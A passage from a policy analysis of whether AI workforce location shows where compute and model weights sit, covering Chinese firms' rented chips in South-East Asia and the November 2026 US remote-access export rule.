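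Even if countries' shares of staff and compute matched exactly, that would not show that the proxy works for a single company. Suppose there are ten companies of equal size, each with all its staff in one country and all its compute in one country, possibly a different one. Seven have their staff in country A and three in country B. If every company trains its models where its staff are, A has 70% of the staff and 70% of the compute, and staff location correctly predicts compute location for all ten.

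Now suppose that three of the seven companies in A rent their chips in B, and that all three companies in B rent theirs in A. A still has 70% of the staff and 70% of the compute, which is now used by four of its own companies and three from B. But staff location now matches compute location for only four of the ten companies. The national totals are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them whether the proxy was always right or mostly wrong.

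An analyst who knows nothing else about a company can use the 72% figure as a starting estimate of the probability that its compute is in the United States. However, the figure is a share of chips, not of companies, and the largest companies own most of the chips. To find out whether staff data improve on this estimate, researchers would have to link particular companies' staff to the chips those companies use.

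### Errors in counting staff

A broad count of AI workers includes many people who have nothing to do with training models. Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) sorted samples of 1,000 profiles from each of 31 countries into three groups. South Korea had the highest proportion of AI researchers and engineers, at 27%, followed by Israel at 23% and Japan at 20%. So even in South Korea, nearly three-quarters of the people counted were software professionals, salespeople, managers or others outside the most relevant group. Interface also warns that the skill categories may miss specialists such as AI chip designers.

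Interface tested its language model on 100 profiles that people had already classified, and it got 80% right. Because the test was so small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. Interface considers the national patterns more reliable than the individual classifications. That is reasonable if the mistakes roughly cancel out, but they may not when one group is small. If 150 of 1,000 AI workers were researchers and engineers, and the model misclassified one in five people in each direction, it would correctly identify 120 of the 150 but wrongly add 170 others, for a total of 290, nearly twice the true number. Interface does not report errors of exactly this pattern, but mistakes of this size could easily obscure a company's small research team.

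Profiles are also self-reported. Some people never create one, and others leave an old employer or city on theirs for years. Interface notes that countries with stronger data-protection norms may have fewer public profiles, and that Revelio weights its figures to adjust for underrepresented roles and places. This weighting can improve a national total, but it can't show which of a company's employees are missing.

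Contractors and remote workers cause larger errors when the data are used to study a single company. A contractor who maintains a company's training cluster may list a staffing agency as the employer, so the company's count misses them. Another who worked on a minor project for three months may list the company itself. A remote engineer may list the office's city, her home city or only a country. These errors hardly change the total for a company with thousands of staff, but if only a dozen people have access to the weights, they can change where that group appears to be.

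China is the largest gap in the data. Interface leaves out the country's domestic workforce because few people there use the profile sites that Revelio relies on. It cites other research suggesting that cities such as Beijing and Shanghai have tech talent pools of more than 500,000. Leaving China out raises every other country's share. If China had 400,000 AI workers, adding them to Interface's 1.6 million would reduce a 16% share for India to about 13%.

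For a Chinese company with offices abroad, the same gap could make it look as if most of the staff work abroad when they don't. Suppose a company has 900 employees in Beijing, 5% of whom have public profiles, and 100 in Singapore, 80% of whom do. An analyst who searched for profiles would find 45 people in Beijing and 80 in Singapore, and conclude that 64% of the staff worked in Singapore when the true figure was 10%.

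## What does staff location show when the compute is rented abroad?

When a company rents chips abroad, the location of its staff does not show where its compute is. It may still indicate who decides what the chips do and who keeps the resulting weights. The best-documented examples are Chinese. Since 2022, American export controls have barred Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's most advanced chips, but until recently the companies could rent them outside China. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Noah Tan, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found in May 2026 that such rentals were legal even in data centres inside the United States. A US rule of November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence for any data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, according to *US curbs China's remote access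 to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

### The reported cases

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. It cited two people with direct knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*, and the many outlets that repeated the story relied on the same two people. Techzine adds that the companies leased capacity from non-Chinese operators, and that training abroad had grown steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had still been allowed to sell to China. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that the companies used H20s abroad, while Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips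 For AI* refers to Nvidia's advanced chips. Asia Financial's version is more plausible, since access to better chips was the main reason to go abroad.

The evidence about Alibaba is now much stronger, because some of it comes from company filings in Singapore. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, a Bloomberg account, describes a service agreement of 8 January 2024 between Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. That June, Apex made a prepayment of up to nearly $474 million. The filings don't give the agreement's purpose, but a person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that it was for renting AI compute. *How Nvidia chips came within reach of Chinese military despite restrictions*, by Mozur and Satariano, cites three people who identified Alibaba as Megaspeed's customer and financial backer. CNA's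 *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* gives a larger figure, about $4.2 billion in prepayments by Apex to Megaspeed and other companies, but it comes from one unnamed person.

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Apex and Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, citing a risk that they would divert chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing. Both denials are about smuggling, and IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Introduced Alibaba to Alleged Chinese Spy Alice Huang* points out that renting chips that stay in Malaysia is a different matter. Alibaba's statement doesn't dispute that it rented them.

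For ByteDance, the main source is a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* summarizes the plan it described, a cluster of about 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell B200 chips that would cost more than $2.5 billion and that Aolani Cloud would own and operate. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* notes that Aolani then had only about $100 million of hardware, and that it was unclear who would pay for the expansion. Tom's Hardware also mentions reports of initial payments, without naming the payer, but neither article describes a cluster that was already running. A smaller arrangement, Aolani's lease of H100s to ByteDance since February 2025, seems better established. Neither Nvidia nor Aolani denied dealing with ByteDance. Nvidia said that the export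 rules of the time allowed such clouds, and Aolani said that it complied with them.

The evidence on INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, is thinner. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company was remotely using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. Noah Tan repeats the report without a second source, and there seems to have been little follow-up, so it is best treated as one newspaper's account. He considers 2,300 chips enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. He also mentions a December 2025 deal in which Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s.

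| Customer | Customer's headquarters | Data centre | Cloud provider's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Malaysia | Singapore |
| ByteDance | China | Malaysia | Unclear; the holding company is in the Cayman Islands |
| INF Tech | China | Indonesia | Not given |
| Tencent | China | Not given | Japan |

### From contract to finished weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, recognised in January 2025 guidance that different companies may own a data centre, guard it, own the chips, manage digital security and use the compute. One Alibaba arrangement seems to have divided these roles among at least three groups. Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre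 owned by the Malaysian company YTL.

Nobody has any weights to copy at the contract stage, and almost anyone involved can stop the project. The chip supplier can refuse to sell, the provider can turn the customer away, and a government can withhold a licence. But a big customer can also gain some power over the provider. Customs records show Megaspeed's first imports of Nvidia chips within a week of Apex's prepayment. Megaspeed offered shares in Speedmatrix as security for the prepayment, so if it had defaulted, Alibaba might have ended up owning the company that ran the chips. Aolani, by contrast, says its customers neither own its chips nor have any claim over them. Workforce data would not distinguish these two arrangements, although the Alibaba contract potentially gave the customer much more control over compute.

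A customer that rents compute abroad can send its training data over a network or have people carry it there. Asia Times relays a Wall Street Journal report from June 2025 that four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers there. The engineers were briefly in the same country as the chips they used, but no count of their employer's staff by country would have included them under Malaysia.

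China has more power over the data transfer than over what happens later in the data centre. According to ZDNet Korea's summary of the Financial Times report, Chinese law forbids companies to send sensitive data abroad, so they still have to train customised models at home. When companies send other data abroad, they keep the original, and a copy is stored on the provider's machines.

The customer's engineers log in remotely to start the training run, watch its progress and fix problems. As in the Norwegian example, the engineers, the provider, the owner of the building and the host government can each stop the run. Nvidia normally has no part in the run once it has sold the chips.

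The provider may also be able to see what it is hosting. Noah Tan writes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, but that they technically could. Encrypting the disks only partly protects the customer, because the weights ordinarily have to be decrypted before the chips can compute with them. Someone with deep enough access to the machines could take a copy, although none of the reports suggests that anyone did this to Alibaba or ByteDance.

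Engineers save checkpoints, copies of the weights at intermediate stages, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of training. Each checkpoint is a working model, though usually less capable than the final version. A full checkpoint also includes the training algorithm's working values, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone. Even a checkpoint seven times the size of Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte download would take less than two and a half hours to copy to another country at ten gigabits per second.

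Staff location doesn't show where a customer keeps its checkpoints, which largely determines how much damage a shutdown can do. If the customer copies a checkpoint home every night, it loses at most a day of training, plus the time it needs to find other chips and adapt its software to them. If all the checkpoints are in the provider's storage, the customer could lose the whole run, and the provider would have the only copies.

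When training ends, the customer downloads the finished weights. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, told Asia Times that a company can send its data abroad, train the model and "import it back". GDS owns a quarter of DayOne, which runs data centres in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre hub, and on the Indonesian island of Batam, so he probably knows the business well, but he also has an interest in presenting export controls as futile. In January 2025 the US government introduced a rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, to control exports of the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, but Stan reports that the government never enforced the rule and formally scrapped it in November 2026.

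Once the customer has downloaded the weights, the provider can no longer prevent it from using the model. The copy on the provider's machines remains until someone deletes it, and the customer cannot easily verify the deletion. Sometimes the customer will leave a copy there on purpose. ByteDance planned to use the Malaysian cluster partly to serve customers outside China, which would require weights on the machines in Malaysia.

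### What the customer's staff location indicates

A customer renting compute normally chooses the model, the data and the length of the run, and expects to keep the result. The location of its staff is therefore reasonable evidence of who directs the training and has the weights afterwards. For Alibaba, this suggests control from China, but that is an inference from how rentals usually work. The reports do not identify who had the credentials or where the finished weights went.

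The inference is weaker for ByteDance. The Decoder notes that the company has sizeable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, and that it wanted the Malaysian cluster for research and development outside China. If a team in Singapore managed the training, the weights might never have been in China. An analyst would need to know which team rented the chips, which a company-wide headcount does not show.

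Staff location is very weak evidence of where the chips are. Alibaba and DeepSeek are both headquartered in Hangzhou, but the Financial Times reported that Alibaba was training in South-East Asia while DeepSeek trained in China, having bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans. Counting each company's employees in Hangzhou would not have revealed this difference. Alibaba could also move all its training between China and Malaysia without relocating any engineers.

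Counting the cloud provider's staff works no better. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*, Megaspeed's LinkedIn profile lists between two and ten employees. Bloomberg's analysis of trade records puts the company's purchases of Nvidia hardware at about $4.6 billion, or at least $460 million per listed employee. The profile may leave out people at subsidiaries, but even a headcount a hundred times larger would be a poor guide to the size of Megaspeed's operation.

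### Is the host or the chip supplier's country really in control?

One could object that if Malaysia can have the power cut and the United States can stop the supply of chips, then those two states control the training run, and the customer's engineers in China merely have permission to use the machines.

Events in November 2026 lend this view some support. Two days after the United States announced its new rule on 16 November, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported the Malaysian government's position. On 24 November Malaysia said it would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies the United States had just blacklisted. Chip sellers went further, warning cloud companies that they would lose their supply of Nvidia chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese customers, according to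 two unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity*. Before the rule, Nvidia had refused supply only to companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese customers.

The rule appears to be affecting Chinese developers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when the company could train its next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Alibaba warned that it might have to change some of its plans for data centres abroad. Within days of the rule, one unnamed source in Shanghai, who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project, guessed that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia might never materialise (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

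Malaysia has always had legal authority over the buildings, but it acted after Washington did, and it advised operators rather than ordering them to disconnect anyone. It also had a strong reason to leave the industry alone. Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A host state whose economy benefits this much from renting out compute may hesitate to cut it off.

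American power over the chips is indirect, and some of it works slowly. Chips already sold keep running after a supplier refuses to sell more. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but according to trade records reported by the New York Times, a Malaysian sister company bought equipment with Nvidia technology until February 2026. If both accounts are right, supplies continued for months after the refusal, perhaps through resellers. The November rule covers existing rentals as well as new ones, but it gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 21 minutes on a fast connection, so a customer would have ample time to copy it out before the deadline.

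Stopping a training run is also a much narrower power than directing one. Malaysia or the United States could have stopped Alibaba's training run at the data centre, but neither could have used the data centre to make Alibaba's engineers train a different model or choose different data. After a stop, the engineers could have continued from a checkpoint if they had one and could find other chips.

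Ending a customer's access to rented chips does not affect weights the customer has already copied out. Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in the same week that the United States announced the rule. Wherever Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max, losing rented chips might delay its successor but would not remove the model from Alibaba's servers.

How much the power to switch off chips matters therefore depends on what an analyst is worried about. If the worry is that an existing model could be used in a cyberattack, the people who have the weights matter most, and the location of the customer's staff is useful evidence. The states that can cut off compute matter a great deal to an analyst asking who will have the best models in two years. A study by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that chips abroad could make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end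 of 2027. Losing them would be a serious setback for China, and probably a worse one for a company that trained its best models on them.

### The dispute over cloud controls

Noah Tan's study came out six months before the November rule, when American officials were still debating whether to use this power. Supporters of restrictions argued that it made no sense to forbid selling a chip to a Chinese company while letting the company use the same chip over a network. They also expected restrictions to make permission to buy chips a more valuable bargaining tool, since Chinese companies would have fewer alternatives.

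Opponents of cutting off China's access to rented compute thought that threatening to do it might be more useful than doing it. Noah Tan summarises their argument that the United States can cut off access only once, and that doing so early would give up future leverage for a small immediate gain. China would have more reason to develop its own chips, and might retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Data centres in other countries might switch to Chinese hardware to avoid the cost of checking their customers for the US government, and the United States would then lose all its power over them. Lau's response to the November rule fits the prediction about Chinese chips, since he expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run. China was already pushing them to do so, though, so the rule may only speed up the change.

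Another objection to cutting off rentals is that they may be useful to American intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. If a Chinese developer trained its model with such a provider, American agencies might learn something about the model, and cutting the developer off would end that opportunity. How much they learn in practice is unknown.

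In May 2026 Chinese companies could legally have used data centres in the United States, but the known cases of renting abroad are mostly in South-East Asia. Noah Tan thinks the most likely reason is that the companies know Washington has more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence within American borders. He offers no direct evidence, and he acknowledges that much less is known about Chinese rentals inside the United States, so some of the apparent preference could be a gap in the reporting. Techzine mentions other possible reasons, such as South-East Asia's stable regulation, fast connections and large modern data centres.

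If fear of American intelligence were the main reason, Chinese companies would probably also avoid American cloud providers in other countries, because the surveillance law applies to the provider. Megaspeed, Aolani and Tencent's Japanese supplier are all non-American, which is consistent with his suggestion. But three providers are too few to settle the question, and American providers may have been warier of Chinese customers.

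## Why do US chip rules look at headquarters instead of staff?

The November 2026 US rule on rented compute applies based on where the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. It covers a Chinese company even if all its engineers work in Singapore, but may not cover a Singaporean company whose engineers nearly all work in Shanghai. American chip controls have classified buyers by headquarters since 2023, and the new rule extends this to renters.

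### How the headquarters test began

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A restriction on a destination leaves an obvious gap, since a Chinese company can have a subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips and use them there. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the rule that took effect on 17 November 2023, addressed this by looking at the buyer as well as the destination. Suppliers have since needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5, even if the company itself is somewhere else. Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. ("Listed country" below means Macau or any country in this group.)

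BIS said the rule was meant to limit China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military. A staff count would serve that aim badly, because a parent company in Shanghai can tell its engineers in Singapore what to train and where to send the results. The choice is probably also practical, because chip sellers have to apply the test before they ship, and they can usually look up a customer's parent but can seldom find out where its employees work. A staff test would also need a cut-off, such as half the employees, and a customer could get below it by hiring outside China.

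The test became harder to follow in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of it into a new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and exporters were unsure whether the older test still applied. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) writes that a decision by the GAO, Congress's audit office, added to the confusion. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the November 2023 requirement still applied, including to companies outside the listed countries with parent companies inside them.

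Meanwhile, BIS had relaxed its policy on some sales to China itself. A notice of January 2026 in the Federal Register (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. It kept the presumption of denial for companies elsewhere with a parent in a listed country. A Chinese company might therefore find it easier to get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for its subsidiary in Singapore, though the parent and the chips would be the same. (One sentence in the notice could be read as keeping the presumption for Chinese companies at home too, but then case-by-case review would help hardly any buyers except the Chinese offices of foreign companies.)

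The January policy does require applicants to list any remote users located in China, Russia or six other places, as well as any whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. A French company's Beijing office would be on the list if it were going to use the chips over a network. This is the closest any of these rules comes to considering workforce location. However, it covers the users of particular chips rather than a company's whole workforce, and only suppliers seeking these licences have to provide the list.

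### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a BIS press release (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using remote computing in third countries. The press release also says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

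Section 744.24, the part on data centres, is formally a control on chips. Suppliers need a licence to export chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if they know the chips are destined for a data centre that the section covers. It covers data centres that provide, or are about to provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to or for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a listed country. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that the chips are destined for such a data centre. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

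The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Chips installed in Texas have not been exported, so the rule does not by its terms cover compute rented there, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out. The earlier finding that Chinese companies could legally rent chips inside the United States therefore still seems to hold, even though the rule is meant to keep American computing power from them.

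A supplier cannot avoid the rule by selling to a data centre before the Chinese customer arrives. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve Japanese companies and a year later rents them to a Chinese one. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, so the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale.

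The 90-day period for data centres already above the threshold to obtain a licence ends on 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one after that date may "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline, because it must have received the licence by then, not just applied for it.

The rule excludes compute used only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks, filters or suggests products or content to users. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese shopping site could therefore rent foreign chips to recommend shoes to its customers, but not to train a chatbot. The same chips may be able to do both jobs, so the exclusion depends on the customer complying or on someone monitoring the work.

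The words "to or for" extend the rule to intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule can apply when a customer from an unlisted country trains, helps to train, or supplies a model for a Chinese company. BIS repealed its 2025 control on exporting model weights at the same time, but who ends up with a model can still affect whether the chip supplier needs a licence.

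Another part of the rule uses headquarters to favour American companies. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. But section 744.24 has no exception for data centres that American companies run, so an American cloud company could bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but need one to rent them to Alibaba.

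### How many chips make 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832 (1,979 × 8). Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group.

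BIS did not convert its threshold into numbers of chips, so the values below are National Law Review's approximations. Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP and rounding up gives the smallest number of chips that exceeds the threshold.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | 12,000,000 ÷ TPP | Units needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757.96 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573.6 | 574 |
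| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333.3 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222.2 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 3.1 | 4 |

A customer can therefore reach the threshold with four racks of the newest chips listed here. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold, but that limit applied to chips shipped rather than access to them.

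The South-East Asian rentals described earlier are far above this threshold. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia were B200s, they had about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s would have about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the threshold.

A rental split between sites can still exceed the limit. A Chinese customer renting 400 H100s at each of two data centres has 6.3 million TPP at each and 12.7 million in total. The total counts if the sites are "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single system. A digital link is enough, so the buildings could be in different cities.

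The threshold is low compared with the computing power needed to train a leading model. Twelve million TPP is equivalent to 750,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips running at 40% of that rate would take about four days to perform 10²³ operations, Our World in Data's cut-off for large models. A training run a thousand times larger, closer to the scale of today's leading models, would take more than ten years. BIS therefore requires licences for many rentals that could not produce a leading model, though a company could use them to adapt one or run one for customers.

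### What counts as a headquarters?

BIS has left "headquartered", the central term of its test, vague. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), which also covers the chip rule, uses the word repeatedly without defining it, as does the May 2026 guidance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a summary of the November rule, mentions no definition in that rule either.

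In *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association asked whether BIS intended a simple test for headquarters, such as where a company is incorporated, or a more subjective one that weighs several connections to a country. SIIA, a software industry group, also asked for a clear definition.

A company's place of incorporation is easy to check, but using it to define headquarters would make the rule nearly useless against some of its obvious targets. Alibaba's publicly traded parent, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, which is not a listed country. Headquarters more plausibly has its ordinary meaning, the main office from which senior managers run the company, in which case the location of executives would matter a great deal. If BIS weighed several connections instead, the location of other staff might count a little, much as a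 company's broader economic links can break a tie in South African tax law.

BIS's answers of December 2023 include an example of a company "located in China but headquartered in the U.S." or an allied country. BIS evidently accepts that a company can operate in China, presumably with staff there, without being headquartered there. In the example, BIS does not explain what makes the headquarters American.

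Some companies have more than one headquarters, and Lenovo told BIS that this is increasingly common among multinationals, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024). Lenovo wanted BIS to exempt a company from certain controls if nobody headquartered in a restricted country directed its daily operations, even if its ultimate parent was in one. Lenovo has a large Chinese business and would probably have benefited, but its proposal resembles tax tests based on who actually makes decisions. It would also be easier to abuse than a test based on the parent's location, because a Chinese parent could wait until its subsidiary had the chips before giving it orders.

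### Three invented companies

Testing for headquarters can give a different result from testing for workforce location. Suppose three companies each want to rent 1,000 H100s already in a Malaysian data centre. Each rental comes to 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, and the data centre has no other customers from listed countries.

The first company has its parent in Shanghai and 450 of its 500 staff in Singapore. The second has its parent in Singapore and 450 of its 500 staff in Shanghai. The third has its parent in California and 200 of its 2,000 staff at a laboratory in Beijing.

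| Company | Does the operator need a licence under section 744.24? | Country of most staff |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese parent, Singapore staff | Yes | Singapore |
| Singapore parent, Chinese staff | Probably not, if managers really run it from Singapore | China |
| US parent, Beijing laboratory | Probably not | United States |

For the first company, headquarters is the better indicator of who directs the training, since the engineers answer to Shanghai. The staff count still matters because Singapore could forbid the 450 people there to export the weights, a form of control that the rule doesn't take into account.

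The second company is harder to classify. If its chief executive and most senior managers also work in Shanghai, and the Singapore office is little more than an address, BIS could well decide that its headquarters is in China. If managers do run the company from Singapore, the rule probably does not apply, but China could still compel an engineer in Shanghai to hand over the weights. The staff count is therefore a better indicator of the risk to the weights here than the location of the headquarters. Companies that have moved their headquarters out of China but kept engineers there raise the same problem.

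For the third company, both indicators point to the United States. But the test applies to a company if either its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's is in a listed country. If the Beijing laboratory were a separate Chinese subsidiary and rented the chips itself, someone could argue that its headquarters was in Beijing. The example in BIS's answers suggests otherwise, but doesn't specify whether the company "located in China" was a subsidiary or a branch. In any case, a supplier would need a licence to ship the chips to Beijing, because China is a restricted destination whoever the buyer is.

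### Does BIS have the authority?

The main legal objection is that BIS is regulating a service, when the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises it only to control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity falls outside the regulations because the provider does not send the user any "commodity, software, or technology". BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to remote access through cloud services, so critics can reasonably question whether it already had that authority.

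BIS can reply that it is still regulating chips. It already required licences for some exports because of what the recipient would do with them, and section 744.24 adds another use to the list. This is a good argument when a supplier is about to ship new chips. It is weaker when the chips are already in Malaysia and the operator takes on a new customer, because BIS then has to call the new rental a transfer. It is weakest when the rental began before the rule and has not changed since. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition a licence for such a rental would lift.

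A data-centre operator may not want to argue the point in court, even if it has a good case. If it ignores the 90-day deadline, it risks losing access to new American chips, and winning a lawsuit two years later would not make up for that.

As of 18 November 2026, the Remote Access Security Act had some support from both parties but had not become law. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Passing it would presumably settle most of the argument over future rentals. BIS could also change the rule, which is in force but open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

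### Were earlier rentals already illegal?

Besides adding section 744.24, BIS announced that the November 2023 rule had already covered some rentals. That rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. In BIS's view, the phrase includes chips in someone else's data centre if such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. BIS told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

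Few people seem to have understood the 2023 rule this way. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says companies from listed countries could rent capacity abroad under the earlier rules, and Noah Tan's Carnegie study still considered such rentals legal in May 2026. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed unnoticed since 2023.

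BIS's earlier statements give little support to its current position. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 policy statement about supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers. BIS called this a red flag for possible uses in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. If many of these sales had already needed a licence, BIS would probably have said so. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since the warning covered customers of any size and the 50% test covers only the largest. "For" can also naturally mean "for the benefit of", but exporters had little reason to guess that the threshold would be 50%.

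Nvidia's reported limit on how much cloud companies could rent to Chinese customers was also half. Nvidia may have had some idea of how BIS read the 2023 rule, or it may have picked half for convenience. Nvidia's limit seems to count all Chinese customers together, while BIS's 50% test seems to consider each company separately. If five Chinese companies each rented 15% of a data centre's chips, their combined 75% would exceed Nvidia's limit, but BIS's test might not apply because no single company would be the primary user.

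The 50% test and the new threshold can also give opposite results. If a Chinese company rents 800 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s, it uses 8% of the compute but 12.7 million TPP, so only section 744.24 covers the rental. If it rents 600 of 1,000, it uses 60% of the compute but only 9.5 million TPP, so only the older rule, as BIS now reads it, applies. The operator of a small data centre therefore cannot assume that keeping a rental under 12 million TPP is enough to avoid both rules.

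BIS's position also makes it harder for operators to keep an existing Chinese customer. To get a licence by February, they must tell BIS about the rental. If the customer uses more than half of the compute, they could be admitting that someone has been breaking the law since 2023.

### Tracing the owners

Even with a clear definition of headquarters, a chip seller would have to find out who is at the top of the ownership chain. Under section 744.24, the seller also has to look into its customer's customers. BIS expects it to obtain information about the data centre's own checks, including whether any customer has a direct or indirect owner or controller that is located in a listed country or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt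 before going ahead.

These checks are broader than the headquarters test. BIS wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs, so the checks cover control as well as ownership and include people located in a listed country. The second invented company might therefore attract attention if its founders lived in Shanghai and owned most of the shares, but the checks do not cover where its engineers work.

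Ownership can be hard to follow even when nobody hides it. Suppose a Beijing investor owns 60% of a Cayman Islands company, which owns 60% of a Singapore company that rents chips. The investor is entitled to 36% of the Singapore company's profits (0.6 × 0.6), but can outvote the other shareholders at both levels and so decide how the Singapore company is run. A seller that looked only at the investor's share of the profits would miss that control. Contracts and loans can give someone similar power without any shares, as Alibaba's arrangement with Megaspeed might have done if Megaspeed had defaulted.

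BIS addresses the problem by penalising ignorance, which gives data centres a reason to question their customers and keep records. It also gives cautious sellers a reason to avoid Chinese customers altogether, including those that would stay below the threshold. The reported warnings from chip sellers to cloud companies suggest this has already begun.

Workforce location could help with these checks, though the rule does not require it. A seller might find that a data centre's supposedly Singaporean customer has nearly all its engineers in Shenzhen and hardly anyone in Singapore. That would be a good reason to ask who owns the company and where its managers work, though it would not prove that its headquarters was in China.

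## Can a government control weights through the nationality of staff?

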